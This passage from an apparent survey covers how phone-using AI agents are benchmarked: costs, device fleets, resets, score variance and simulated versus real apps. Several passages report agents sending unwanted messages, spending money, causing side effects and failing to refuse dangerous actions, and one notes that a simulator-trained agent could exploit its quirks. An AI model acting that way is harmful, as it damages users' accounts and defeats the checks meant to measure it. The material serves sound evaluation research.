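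Tests on commercial apps need less code of this kind but a lot of manual work. For MobileBench-OL, annotators carried out each task on a phone, and experts wrote a rule listing the screen elements and taps that only successful runs contain. The team then collected at least five runs per task and corrected the rules that misjudged them. Wu and colleagues paid annotators at least $0.50 per step. Demonstrating all 770 distinct tasks once takes about 5,300 steps in total. If the rate applied to those steps, the demonstrations cost at least $2,650, not counting the experts' time.

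*SPA-BENCH* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) uses no task-specific code. Annotators demonstrated 340 tasks on phones and, for the 300 that use a single app, listed the text that the final screen should contain. Software looks for this text, and GPT-4o then judges the runs that contain it. This makes tasks cheaper to add, but evaluators have to pay for a model's judgement whenever they test an agent.

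Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) had 181 candidate tasks for *PhoneHarness*, which tests agents that can use command-line tools as well as the screen, but they scored agents on only 124 of them. They explain that every task needs a working checker and human validation.

### Running the tests

Im and colleagues found live runs about five times slower than recorded ones because the agent has to wait for the apps. In MobileBench-OL, for example, the phone pauses for three seconds after every action. If an agent completed all 1,080 tasks in the same number of steps as the demonstrations, these pauses alone would add up to almost six hours. Evaluators can shorten the run by dividing the tasks among several phones.

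The table shows what five agents using GPT-4o cost to run on SPA-BENCH's 150 English single-app tasks. The last two columns are estimates that assume ten steps per task and one emulator.

| Agent | Success rate | Seconds per step | Model cost per step | Time for 150 tasks | Model cost for 150 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3A | 48.7% | 9.6 | $0.116 | 4 hours | $174 |
| M3A | 64.0% | 19.3 | $0.092 | 8 hours | $138 |
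| AutoDroid | 32.7% | 34.0 | $0.008 | 14 hours | $12 |
| SeeAct | 39.3% | 41.2 | $0.046 | 17 hours | $69 |
| MobileAgentV2 | 43.3% | 56.1 | $0.067 | 23 hours | $101 |

A computer with 24 processor cores and 64 GB of memory can run up to eight emulators at once, which would cut M3A's eight hours to about one. Using the model would still cost the same, and running the test four times would quadruple that cost.

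Weak agents can take longer to test because they often continue until they run out of steps. SeeAct reached the step limit in 77.3% of tasks, compared with 15.3% for M3A. In the *PhoneHarness* tests, three agents averaged 155–202 seconds per task overall, but 131–146 seconds on the tasks they completed.

Recorded tests avoid the cost of devices, but the model still costs money to run. In its best set-up, GPT-4.1 cost about $0.16 per MobiBench task, or $79 for all 508. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning from none to the highest setting increased the time per task from 43 to 134 seconds, while its success rate rose only from 40.6% to 44.3%.

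### Keeping phones and apps working

Emulators are easy to copy, but many commercial apps detect them and do not run properly, so some companies have built large fleets of physical phones. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker Xiaomi, describes hundreds of phones and dozens of tablets from nearly ten brands, along with hundreds of emulated devices for apps that run on them. The phones cover the 100 commercial apps with the most traffic. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from another phone maker, vivo, also describes hundreds of phones with signed-in accounts.

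These companies need so many devices mainly for training, in which a model attempts the same tasks many times. Testing takes far fewer devices; Wu and colleagues, for example, used three phones for MobileBench-OL.

Each phone needs regular attention. Before Xiaomi's engineers add one to the pool, they install the apps, log in, use the accounts for a while so they look normal, and handle permission requests. A phone can later go offline, get logged out, or enter a cooling-off period after an app flags it as suspicious. Xiaomi's scheduling software therefore assigns a task only when a working phone requests one. When a login expires or an app requires verification, a staff member operates the phone through a web browser to fix the problem.

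The checks need maintenance too. Im and colleagues warn that an app update can invalidate a check without causing a visible error. For example, a rule that checks for a button labelled "Customer Service" will mark successful runs as failures if the company renames the button "Help". A sudden drop in an agent's score may therefore come from the checker. When Chen and colleagues built SPA-BENCH, they tried their tasks on different devices and app versions, and they repeated this validation before their experiments.

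Tasks can become impossible even if the check still works. Zeng and colleagues lost 21% of their tasks on Chinese phone apps to failed logins and other problems before they scored any agents.

Companies accept this expense because emulator scores can be a poor guide to performance on commercial apps. UI-Venus-1.5-30B-A3B scored 77.6% on AndroidWorld but 21.0% on RealMobile, Xiaomi's test of 100 tasks on physical phones. Xiaomi's own model scored about the same on AndroidWorld, at 78.9%, but reached 72.0% on RealMobile. Part of that 51-point lead may come from practice with the same apps, because Xiaomi trained the model on its own fleet.

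### Payments, messages and other side effects

An agent using a real account can spend money, contact people and delete data. One RealMobile task asks the agent to send a private message to Lei Jun, Xiaomi's chief executive, on the video app Douyin. Each successful run sends another message, which no reset can undo. Another task asks the agent to delete a Weibo account. The agent should refuse, but if it obeys, it could delete an account that other tasks need.

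As a precaution, live tests often stop just before an irreversible step. RealMobile tasks that involve a payment end at the final confirmation page, and a MobileBench-OL task to book a courier ends before the agent submits the order. The hotel task would stop with the right room and price on the screen, so it would test whether the agent can find and select the room, but not whether it can complete the booking.

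On the vivo phones, software also checks every action and blocks those that involve money, private data or prohibited content. Agents can hand control to a person, and vivo's benchmark fails an agent that gets past a payment decision without doing so. Blocking an action prevents harm but changes the test, because the agent never encounters what would have followed.

RealMobile gives a score of zero to any run that breaks certain rules, such as sending a message to the wrong person or buying virtual coins without permission. This discourages developers from building reckless agents, but it can't stop an agent from sending a message during a run, because the software applies the rules after the run has ended.

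*PhoneHarness* divides sensitive tasks into those an agent may complete, those that need the user's confirmation first, and those it should never do automatically. On the benchmark's 30 safety tasks, four combinations of models refused dangerous actions 80–90% of the time, so each failed to refuse in three to six tasks. Evaluators who test on real accounts therefore can't rely on the agent's judgement to prevent damage.

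### Resetting the device

A reset should give every run the same starting point. Without a reset, for example, a video that an agent liked in one run is still liked in the next, and tapping the button again removes the like.

| Method | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a snapshot | Returns an emulator to a saved state, including its apps, logins and settings | Doesn't change data on a company's server |
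| Clearing data with code | Empties a database or deletes files before each task | Needs access to the app's data |
| Running the opposite task | An agent undoes the change through the app | The agent can fail |
| Cleaning up by hand | A person undoes the change | Slow |
| Accepting either state | The checker passes a run if the result was already there | The agent may have less to do |

In SPA-BENCH, Chen and colleagues restore the emulator from a snapshot at the start of each cycle of tasks, but someone then has to undo by hand changes stored elsewhere, such as new channel subscriptions. The tasks within a cycle use different details, such as folder names, so that an earlier task is less likely to affect a later one.

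Wu and colleagues rely mainly on opposite tasks, because their physical phones run commercial apps whose data they can't reset directly. They divide their tasks into four groups:

- Some tasks need their own reset, such as turning off the simplified "senior mode" in the shopping app Pinduoduo.
- Several tasks can share a reset, such as clearing the search history in a news app.
- Some tasks need no reset because they leave nothing behind that would affect another run.
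- Some changes are impossible to undo, such as marking all messages as read. For these, the checker accepts more than one outcome.

After each round of testing, UI-TARS-1.5 carries out 255 reset tasks. People who checked the results judged about 94% of them successful. The same model completed only 61% of MobileBench-OL's basic tasks, but the reset instructions describe each step in detail, including where to find the buttons. About 14 resets still fail per round, and these failures can affect the next round unless someone corrects them. Wu and colleagues run the resets only after a whole round, so if an agent turns on senior mode in Pinduoduo, the mode may stay on during later tasks in that app.

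In one RealMobile task, the agent has to like a video, save it and give its creator virtual coins. Spending the coins is irreversible, so if the account has none left, the agent gets full credit for confirming that. This avoids penalising the agent for coins spent in an earlier run, but the two versions of the task are not equally difficult.

When an expired login or network fault ruins a run, vivo's evaluators discard it, reset the phone and try again. This removes variation unrelated to the agent, but it can inflate the score if they blame the environment for the agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks, and the evaluators wrongly discard a tenth of its failures. Out of 100 runs, they keep 60 successes and 36 failures, which gives a score of 60/96, or 62.5%.

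### Why repeated runs differ

Even a perfect reset wouldn't make every run identical. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents repeatedly on the same OSWorld tasks and traced their unreliability to randomness during the run, ambiguous instructions and changes in the agent's strategy. Live scores can also change with the device, the apps and how evaluators set up the agent.

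| Source of variation | Example | Way to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It chooses a different action on the same screen | Fix the random seed and average several runs |
| Task details | An expense category is visible in one run and off the screen in another | Reuse the same details |
| Leftover state | A file picker puts recently used files first | Reset more often and keep the same task order |
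| Timing | The software takes a screenshot during an animation | Wait until the screen settles |
| App updates | A button moves to another menu | Keep the same app version |
| Changing content | A hotel sells out | Control the server or use a simulated app |
| Agent set-up | One team gives the model a summary of each step | Use the same code and settings |

A model's output can still vary when its random seed is fixed. *AndroidFlux* explains that a server processing several requests together can add numbers in a different order depending on which requests it receives. The resulting rounding differences are tiny, but they can occasionally change the output even if the model always picks its most likely answer.

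Small differences on the screen can also change a test's result. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), a paper on agents that improve their own supporting software, reports that the first screenshots after two clean resets one minute apart differed in details such as the clock. In another example, two runs of the same desktop task had the same first four steps, diverged at the fifth and received opposite scores.

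Other failures are consistent but have little to do with the agent's reasoning. *PreAct* (2026), a paper on agents that reuse earlier solutions, lists three AndroidWorld tasks that failed with five random seeds, with both Claude and Gemini, and under every setting tested. Turning on Wi-Fi failed because the status bar reading was out of date, raising the brightness to its maximum failed because the slider didn't respond to the scroll command, and drawing in a browser failed because the canvas was missing from the UI hierarchy. *PreAct* treats these tasks as a limit of the benchmark, but an agent that saw the canvas in a screenshot or dragged the slider might complete them. Together, the three failures lower the score by 2.6 points, and repeating the test would not show that the set-up caused them.

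### How much scores change between runs

*AndroidFlux* ran several models four times each on AndroidWorld, with the same emulator snapshot, app versions, task list and random seeds. For four of these models, the table shows how many of the 116 tasks each completed.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 46 | 46 | 46 | 47 | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
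| GUI-Owl-7B | 73 | 71 | 68 | 71 | 61.0% | 4.3 points |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 63.8% | 0 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 77 | 74 | 76 | 79 | 66.0% | 4.3 points |

A range of 4.3 points equals five tasks, enough to reverse the order of two similar models. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B was 2.2 points ahead of GUI-Owl-1.5-4B on average but tied with it in the second run. Coati's three trials on AndroidWorld differed by up to 6.9 points.

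An agent's overall pass rate can stay nearly the same between runs even when its results on individual tasks change. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on interface elements such as menus and date pickers, ran several models twice on the same 278 tasks. Their pass rates changed by at most 1.4 points. But GPT-5 mini, in one of its set-ups, had the same outcome in both runs on only 92.1% of the tasks. The other 22 tasks switched between pass and fail, 13 in one direction and nine in the other.

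Results change between runs more often in longer desktop tasks. *GUI-HARVEST* found that, depending on the model, 11.8–20.4% of tasks scored zero in at least one of three runs and above zero in another. A developer who examines one failed run may therefore be trying to fix a problem that won't appear next time.

The variation on AndroidWorld is about what one would expect if most tasks had a predictable outcome. If task i has a probability pᵢ of success, and the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of the score over n tasks is

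√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)) / n

A task that the agent always passes or always fails adds nothing to this sum. GUI-Owl-7B's four scores have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The formula gives the same figure if the agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 17 of the 116 tasks and always gets the same result on each of the other 99.

### Sampling error

Repeated runs show how much a score varies on the same tasks. A separate uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, since another 116 tasks of the same kind would give a different score. If p is the success rate and the tasks are a random sample, the standard error for one run is

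SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an agent that completes half of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks:

SE = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 116) = 0.046

The standard error is 4.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) is about ±9 points. For a score of 86.5%, the interval is about ±6 points. Coati's 86.5% and Holo4-27B's 85.1% are therefore far too close to show which agent would do better on other tasks. Halving the interval would require four times as many tasks.

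Running the same tasks again helps much less. For GUI-Owl-7B, the standard error of a single run is 4.5 points, and only a small part of that comes from variation between runs. Averaging four runs halves that part, but the overall standard error falls only to 4.3 points. Xiaomi averages its scores over four runs because they vary widely. This makes the scores more repeatable but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having only 100 tasks in RealMobile.

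Two agents can be compared more precisely if they do the same tasks, because a difficult set of tasks lowers both scores. Suppose agent A completes 64 of 116 tasks and agent B completes 58, including 13 that only A completes and seven that only B completes. A's score is 5.2 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of about ±7.5 points. If the agents had done separate sets of tasks, the interval would be about ±13 points. Even the narrower interval includes zero, so the evidence doesn't show that A is better. An evaluator needs both agents' results for each task to calculate the narrower interval.

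Recorded tests usually have much narrower confidence intervals because they contain many more steps. For example, a dataset of 1,500 tasks averaging 5.5 steps each has 8,250 steps. If an agent matched half of them and the steps were independent, the interval would be ±1.1 points.

Steps within a task are not independent, however. An agent that misunderstands the task or doesn't know the app is likely to get several of its steps wrong. If every task has m steps and ρ is the correlation between the results of two steps in the same task, the standard error over N steps becomes

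SE = √(p(1 − p) / N) × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, the interval in the example widens to ±1.5 points. With ρ = 1, where an agent gets either all or none of a task's steps right, it widens to ±2.5 points. That is still much narrower than AndroidWorld's ±9, because the dataset has 1,500 tasks instead of 116. Tasks in the same app may also have related results, which would widen the interval further.

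A narrow interval only means that step accuracy would be similar on other recorded tasks of the same kind. It doesn't correct for valid actions that the dataset counts as wrong, however many steps the dataset contains.

### Differences in agent set-up

The software around a model can change its score much more than repeating the test does. In the GUI-Libra experiments, adding step summaries raised the AndroidWorld scores of two Qwen3-VL models by about nine points. *AndroidFlux* reports an average of 39.9% for Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, almost 13 points above the GUI-Libra team's score without summaries for what appears to be the same model. The four *AndroidFlux* runs differed by less than one point. Two published AndroidWorld scores may therefore not be comparable, even if each is repeatable.

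Im and colleagues found a much larger effect on MobiBench. GPT-4.1 completed 4.7% of the tasks when given only a plain screenshot, but 42.7% in its best set-up, which added a list of screen elements and summaries of earlier steps. MobiBench uses stored screens, so changes in the device or apps can't explain the difference.

Giving every model the same set-up makes a comparison easier to interpret, but the choice of set-up can still favour some models. On MobiBench, GPT-4.1 scored 42.7% and GPT-4.1 mini scored 24.6% when they returned only an action. When they had to write out their reasoning first, GPT-4.1 fell slightly to 40.9% and GPT-4.1 mini rose to 32.7%, which narrowed the gap from 18 points to eight. Evaluators who want to know how well each model can perform have to tune the set-up for each one. This adds to the cost, and anyone repeating the test has to reproduce those set-ups too.

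Extra tools also change what a test measures. In the *PhoneHarness* tests, the model Seed2.0-Pro completed 62.1% of the tasks when it worked mainly through the screen and 75.0% when it also had command-line and other tools. Most of the gain came from tasks such as creating documents and sending email, where its success rate rose from 28.6% to 74.3%. On tasks within a single app that depended on the screen, its success rate fell from 76.7% to 63.3%. The higher overall score therefore doesn't mean the agent became better at operating apps.

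### Scores that go out of date

Evaluators can reproduce a score on a recorded dataset exactly if they keep the model's answers and the scoring code. The stored screens stay the same, so a new agent faces the same test as an old one. But the apps keep changing. If a travel app moves its free-cancellation filter to another page, an agent still gets credit for tapping the old location, and evaluators can't tell from the score that the route no longer works.

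Some live tests, such as AndroidWorld, keep old versions of their apps so that results remain comparable, but their tasks gradually become less like those in current apps. Installing an old version of a commercial app isn't enough to recreate the original test, because the app still gets prices, recommendations and some of its pages from the company's servers.

Two months after building MobileBench-OL, Wu and colleagues installed the latest versions of its apps and found that agents' scores changed by no more than 5%. Some of that change may have been ordinary variation between runs. They recommend the original versions for reproducing their results, but consider the latest versions suitable for comparing two agents if evaluators test both at the same time. Two months is short compared with the life of many recorded datasets. For example, researchers were still using AndroidControl in 2026,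 two years after its release.

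## Simulated apps as a middle course

Some developers build a working imitation of a commercial app, including the part that would normally run on the company's servers. The agent can tap and type freely, as in any live test, but the tester can read, edit and restore all the data the agent can change.

In such a copy, the hotel task can include the booking itself. The tester fills the copy with New York hotels, some over $200 or without free cancellation, and the agent books a room with imaginary money. The checker reads the reservation record directly, and the tester restores the original data before the next run. WebArena's shop and forum work similarly, but the newer simulations imitate particular commercial phone apps.

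A graph dataset also responds to the agent, but it can only show recorded screens. A simulated app computes the next screen from its stored data, so it can handle a combination of filters that nobody tried while building it.

### Building a simulated app

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AppSim-Bench*, describe copies of 17 apps, nine Chinese and eight English, including WeChat, Amazon, Booking.com and Uber Eats. They built each one in roughly five stages:

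1. They chose the tasks first, starting from everyday phone use described by 15 volunteers.
2. They defined the data those tasks need. A WeChat user has a name, a picture and a status, but no record of the last login, because no task depends on it.
3. They listed the screens and the routes between them, and took screenshots of the real app along each task's path.
4. A coding agent, an AI system that writes software, produced a first version from this material. Developers then tried it out and had it corrected.
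5. They added logs and data fields that a checker can read, such as a list of sent messages or the status of an order.

The coding agent did much of the work, but people had to correct every page. Ten pages of the Uber Eats copy took 2 hours and 22 minutes and needed 23 rounds of correction. Typical faults were wrong quantities in the shopping cart and shops that didn't respond to taps on the map.

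Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MobileGym*, go further and simulate the whole phone in a web browser, with 12 everyday apps and 16 system apps such as contacts and settings. They describe each app's navigation as an extended finite-state machine, a set of rules in which the result of an action depends on stored data as well as on the current page. If s is the page, a the action and d the data, each rule has the form

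(s, a, d) → (s′, d′)

where s′ is the next page and d′ the updated data. For example, tapping the button on another user's profile can open a panel of recommendations if the agent doesn't yet follow that user, and a menu for unfollowing if it does.

The data has two main layers. One holds more than 190,000 posts, products and other public items, which stay fixed. The other is much smaller and holds whatever the agent can change. The app combines the two to draw each screen. Copying a phone's state in the middle of a task takes few resources because the tester only has to save and restore the smaller layer.

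| | AppSim-Bench | MobileGym |
|---|---|---|
| Apps | 17 | 28 |
| Test tasks | 557 | 256 templates |
| Runs on | Android 13 | A web browser |
| Reported effort | 2 h 22 min for ten pages of one app | About 60 person-days for all apps |
| Agents tested | 19 | 9 |
| Best score | 50.3% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 58.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The two effort figures aren't comparable, because MobileGym's figure includes exploring the real apps, writing data and testing. An everyday app took three to four person-days. Once the tools were in place, one developer working with coding agents added 30 tasks in about eight hours, or 16 minutes per task.

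Developers have also tried leaving more of the work of building the apps to a coding agent. In one collection of 63 simulated apps, a model writes a product description, turns it into a web page that needs no server, and then reviews and extends its own code, in one case 15 times. People supply and verify the tasks. The best of five agents completed 42.5% of the 120 tasks, while people completed 92.1%.

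### Pages that nobody built

A simulated app contains only the parts of the real app needed for its tasks. In AppSim-Bench, buttons that would lead to other parts open a page marked as under development. This can help an agent that has pressed the wrong button, because the page makes the mistake clear immediately, whereas in the real app the agent might continue in the wrong direction.

Feng and colleagues found that an agent opened one of these pages and still completed its task in 28 of 654 runs (4.3%), which they treat as an upper limit on how much the unbuilt pages could have raised the scores. The share was 7.3% for GPT-5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. If GPT-5's success rate on the six apps they examined was close to its overall 33.4%, up to about a fifth of its successes could have depended on the message. The count leaves out errors that work against the agent, which can occur when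 a valid route runs through an unbuilt page and the agent has to find another.

The copies look fairly convincing, but people can often tell them apart from the originals. Feng and colleagues showed seven people matching screens from real and simulated apps and asked which was real. For single screenshots, the viewers were undecided in 46.3% of cases. When they chose, they were right 81% of the time, rising to 85% for sequences of screens.

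### What control of the data makes possible

A tester can check a simulated app for damage as well as for success. MobileGym compares all the data the agent could have changed with its state before the run, and reports any change the task didn't call for. This would catch the agent that texts a wrong number before the right one, which AndroidWorld's printed check would miss. Nine agents were tested, and each caused such side effects in between 4.7% and 14.5% of its runs. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest rate of side effects, even though it completed 45.7% of the tasks, the third-best result.

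Testers can also let agents finish tasks that would be unsafe on a real account. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 64.3% of its attempts at seven payment tasks, such as transferring money. Wu and colleagues found no explicit refusals when they inspected runs on payments and other high-risk tasks.

Simulation also makes live testing much faster. Each simulated phone needs about 400 MB of memory and starts in three seconds. Wu and colleagues measured about 4.5 GB and 78 seconds for AndroidWorld's emulator, although the AndroidWorld paper reports 2 GB of memory. Wu and colleagues ran 256 simulated phones at once on one server and finished all 256 test tasks in about six minutes. That speed also requires enough computing power to run the model for 256 agents at once, which the 400 MB per phone doesn't include.

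Full control doesn't guarantee that the checker is correct. Wu and colleagues had people carry out every task from start to finish to look for missing outcomes. In AppSim-Bench, reviewers completed some tasks correctly and failed others on purpose, and found no errors in the checker's verdicts. Even so, all 19 agents failed the same 159 tasks (28.5%). Feng and colleagues attribute these failures to the agents, and one of their examples supports this explanation. Agents had to add up the prices of the three most expensive items in a long Amazon cart. Their totals were all too low, as they would be if the agents had stopped scrolling early.

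### A training gain that carried over to a phone

The most detailed comparison with real apps comes from an experiment in which Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, in MobileGym. They used a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each task eight times from the same starting point and learns from the better attempts. After ten rounds, its success rate on the 256 test tasks had risen from 9.4% to 22.2%.

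They then used a physical phone with real apps, a Redmi Note 12 Turbo, to test the model as it was before and after training. They left out 189 tasks in which both versions had failed at least three of four simulated runs, since there was no gain to look for. Of the other 67, they left out eight that they couldn't reproduce safely or equivalently on the phone. The project's code page, *MobileGym* (2026), gives the results for the remaining 59 in three groups.

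| Simulator result used to choose the tasks | Tasks | Simulated, before | Phone, before | Simulated, after | Phone, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly failed before, mostly passed after | 23 | 2.2% | 17.4% | 80.7% | 73.9% |
| Mostly passed both times | 18 | 95.8% | 61.1% | 95.8% | 94.4% |
| In between | 18 | 12.5% | 22.2% | 52.6% | 50.0% |
| All | 59 | 33.9% | 32.2% | 76.7% | 72.9% |

If S₀ and S₁ are the simulated scores before and after training, and R₀ and R₁ the scores on the phone, the share of the gain that carried over is

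(R₁ − R₀) / (S₁ − S₀) = 40.7 / 42.8 = 95.1%

This figure depends partly on improvements that didn't appear in the simulator. The model completed 24 more tasks on the phone after training, but six of them were in the middle row, where its simulated score hadn't changed. In the other two rows, it gained the equivalent of about 25 tasks in the simulator and 18 on the phone, so about 71% of the simulated gain carried over.

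With only 59 tasks, each tried once on the phone, the 95% interval for the gain is also wide, at least ±12 points, so the share carried over could be anywhere from about two-thirds to one and a quarter. The 40.7-point gain applies only to tasks selected because at least one version of the model could often do them. To check the rest, Wu and colleagues ran 15 of the 189 tasks that both versions had mostly failed, and both failed all 15 on the phone.

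They describe the experiment as an existence proof, and it shows that practice in simulated apps can make a model considerably better at using real ones. One task was to publish a post in a Reddit community that required a tag on each post. The untrained model kept tapping the greyed-out "Post" button until it ran out of steps. The trained model identified the tag field as compulsory, filled it in and published the post, although its training had not included this requirement.

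### Why that doesn't make the scores interchangeable

A training gain can carry over in full even if the simulated scores are wrong. If a model improves from 60% to 80% in a simulator and from 30% to 50% on a phone, the full 20-point gain carries over, but both simulated scores are 30 points too high. If the simulator overstates another model's score by only 10 points, it may also rank the two models in the wrong order.

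Conversely, a simulator might score existing agents accurately, but an agent trained in it could learn to exploit its peculiarities. Further improvements in that agent's simulated score might then not carry over to a phone.

In the Redmi experiment, the untrained model's overall success rates in the simulator and on the real device were 1.7 points apart, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The simulator overstated the model's success rate by 35 points on the tasks the model usually passed and understated it by 15 and 10 points in the other two groups. The simulated and real results must therefore have differed on the equivalent of at least 11 of the 59 tasks. After training, the two success rates differed by no more than seven points in any group.

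Some of the understatement comes from how MobileGym collects answers. An agent that has to report a fact must open a separate app and enter the fact in a form, so that a correct answer isn't rejected for reading "three activities" instead of "3". On the phone, the agent could answer in words. On 12 tasks of this kind, the untrained model passed 2.1% of runs in simulation and 25% on the phone.

### Do simulated and real apps rank agents alike?

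The Redmi experiment provides little evidence on whether the simulator ranks models correctly. It compares two versions of one model that were more than 40 points apart, and almost any simulator would put them in the right order.

The developers of the 63 simulated apps ran five agents on 20 tasks in 17 real apps, with people judging the results. The agents ranked in the same order as in the simulation, which would happen one time in 120 if the two sets of scores were unrelated. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B came last in both, although its published AndroidWorld score of about 70% is close to the highest among the other four. The real tasks were similar to the simulated ones but not identical, and with 20 tasks the sampling error on a single score can reach 22 points. The result is good evidence that simulation can separate strong agents from weak ones, but it does little to show that simulation can rank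 agents a few points apart.

RealMobile, Xiaomi's test on physical phones, allows a rougher check. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* gives RealMobile scores for several models that were also tested in the simulators. The tasks and set-ups differ, and the versions of Seed 2.0 and UI-TARS-1.5 may differ too.

| Model | AppSim-Bench | MobileGym | RealMobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.6% | 58.8% | 85.0% |
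| Seed 2.0 | 29.3% | 52.0% | 80.0% |
| Seed 1.8 | 32.1% | | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.3% | | 60.0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (thinking) | | 15.1% | 26.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 22.6% | 13.8% | 24.0% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | | 15.4% | 16.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first and Seed 2.0 second on both MobileGym and RealMobile, far ahead of three small models whose order could easily be due to chance. AppSim-Bench results match RealMobile less closely, with a rank correlation of only 0.3 across the five shared models. Claude Opus 4.7 leads Seed 2.0 by 21 points on AppSim-Bench but trails it by 20 on RealMobile. The simulation may not be the cause, since Feng and colleagues used one kind of prompt and action format for Claude and Gemini and another for Seed.

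### The dispute over realism

The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* argues that simulated apps differ from real ones in the situations an agent meets and in how the app behaves on the phone. On a real account, a login can expire, a payment can require authentication, or fraud checks can interrupt the task with a CAPTCHA. Xiaomi therefore trains its agent mainly on physical phones.

In MobileGym, Wu and colleagues reply with the slogan "Behavioural fidelity, not pixel fidelity". They argue that an agent only sees screenshots and sends actions, so a simulator needs to respond realistically but doesn't need the company's servers. They point out that successful runs were similar in length, with the trained model averaging 10.1 steps in simulation and 12.2 on the phone for tasks that involved changing something in an app.

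This is a better answer to a complaint about appearance than to Xiaomi's, because an expired login is part of an app's behaviour. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator leaves out fraud checks, sudden delays and changing recommendations unless somebody programs them in. Their comparison on the Redmi phone also left out eight tasks, including some of the disputed cases. Three of the eight made irreversible changes to an account, and four needed account histories that they couldn't recreate.

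Xiaomi's evidence doesn't settle the matter either. The report treats the low RealMobile scores of other phone agents, such as 33% for MAI-UI-8B, as evidence that training on emulators and recordings transfers poorly. But those agents differ from Xiaomi's in much more than their training environment. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points higher than Xiaomi's model, so a model can evidently do well on these phones without training on Xiaomi's fleet.

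A better test would run perhaps ten agents, some of them close in ability, on the same tasks in a simulated app and the real one, several times each. Repeated runs would show how much of the disagreement between simulated and real results is ordinary variation. The sample would have to be larger than those used so far, because if two agents get different results on 30 of 100 tasks, the 95% interval for the gap between them is about ±11 points. People would also label the cause of each failure on the phone. If logins, fraud checks and delays cause most of the phone failures among agents that succeed in simulation, Xiaomi's objection is right. The developers could then add those events to the simulator and check whether its results match the phone's more closely.

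Comparing simulated apps with physical phones for training requires a separate experiment. Researchers could train two copies of one model, one in each setting, on the same tasks for the same number of attempts, and then test both on real apps that neither had used. Because simulated attempts cost much less, researchers could instead give both copies the same budget. The copy trained in simulated apps would then get more attempts, and might perform better even if it learned less from each one.
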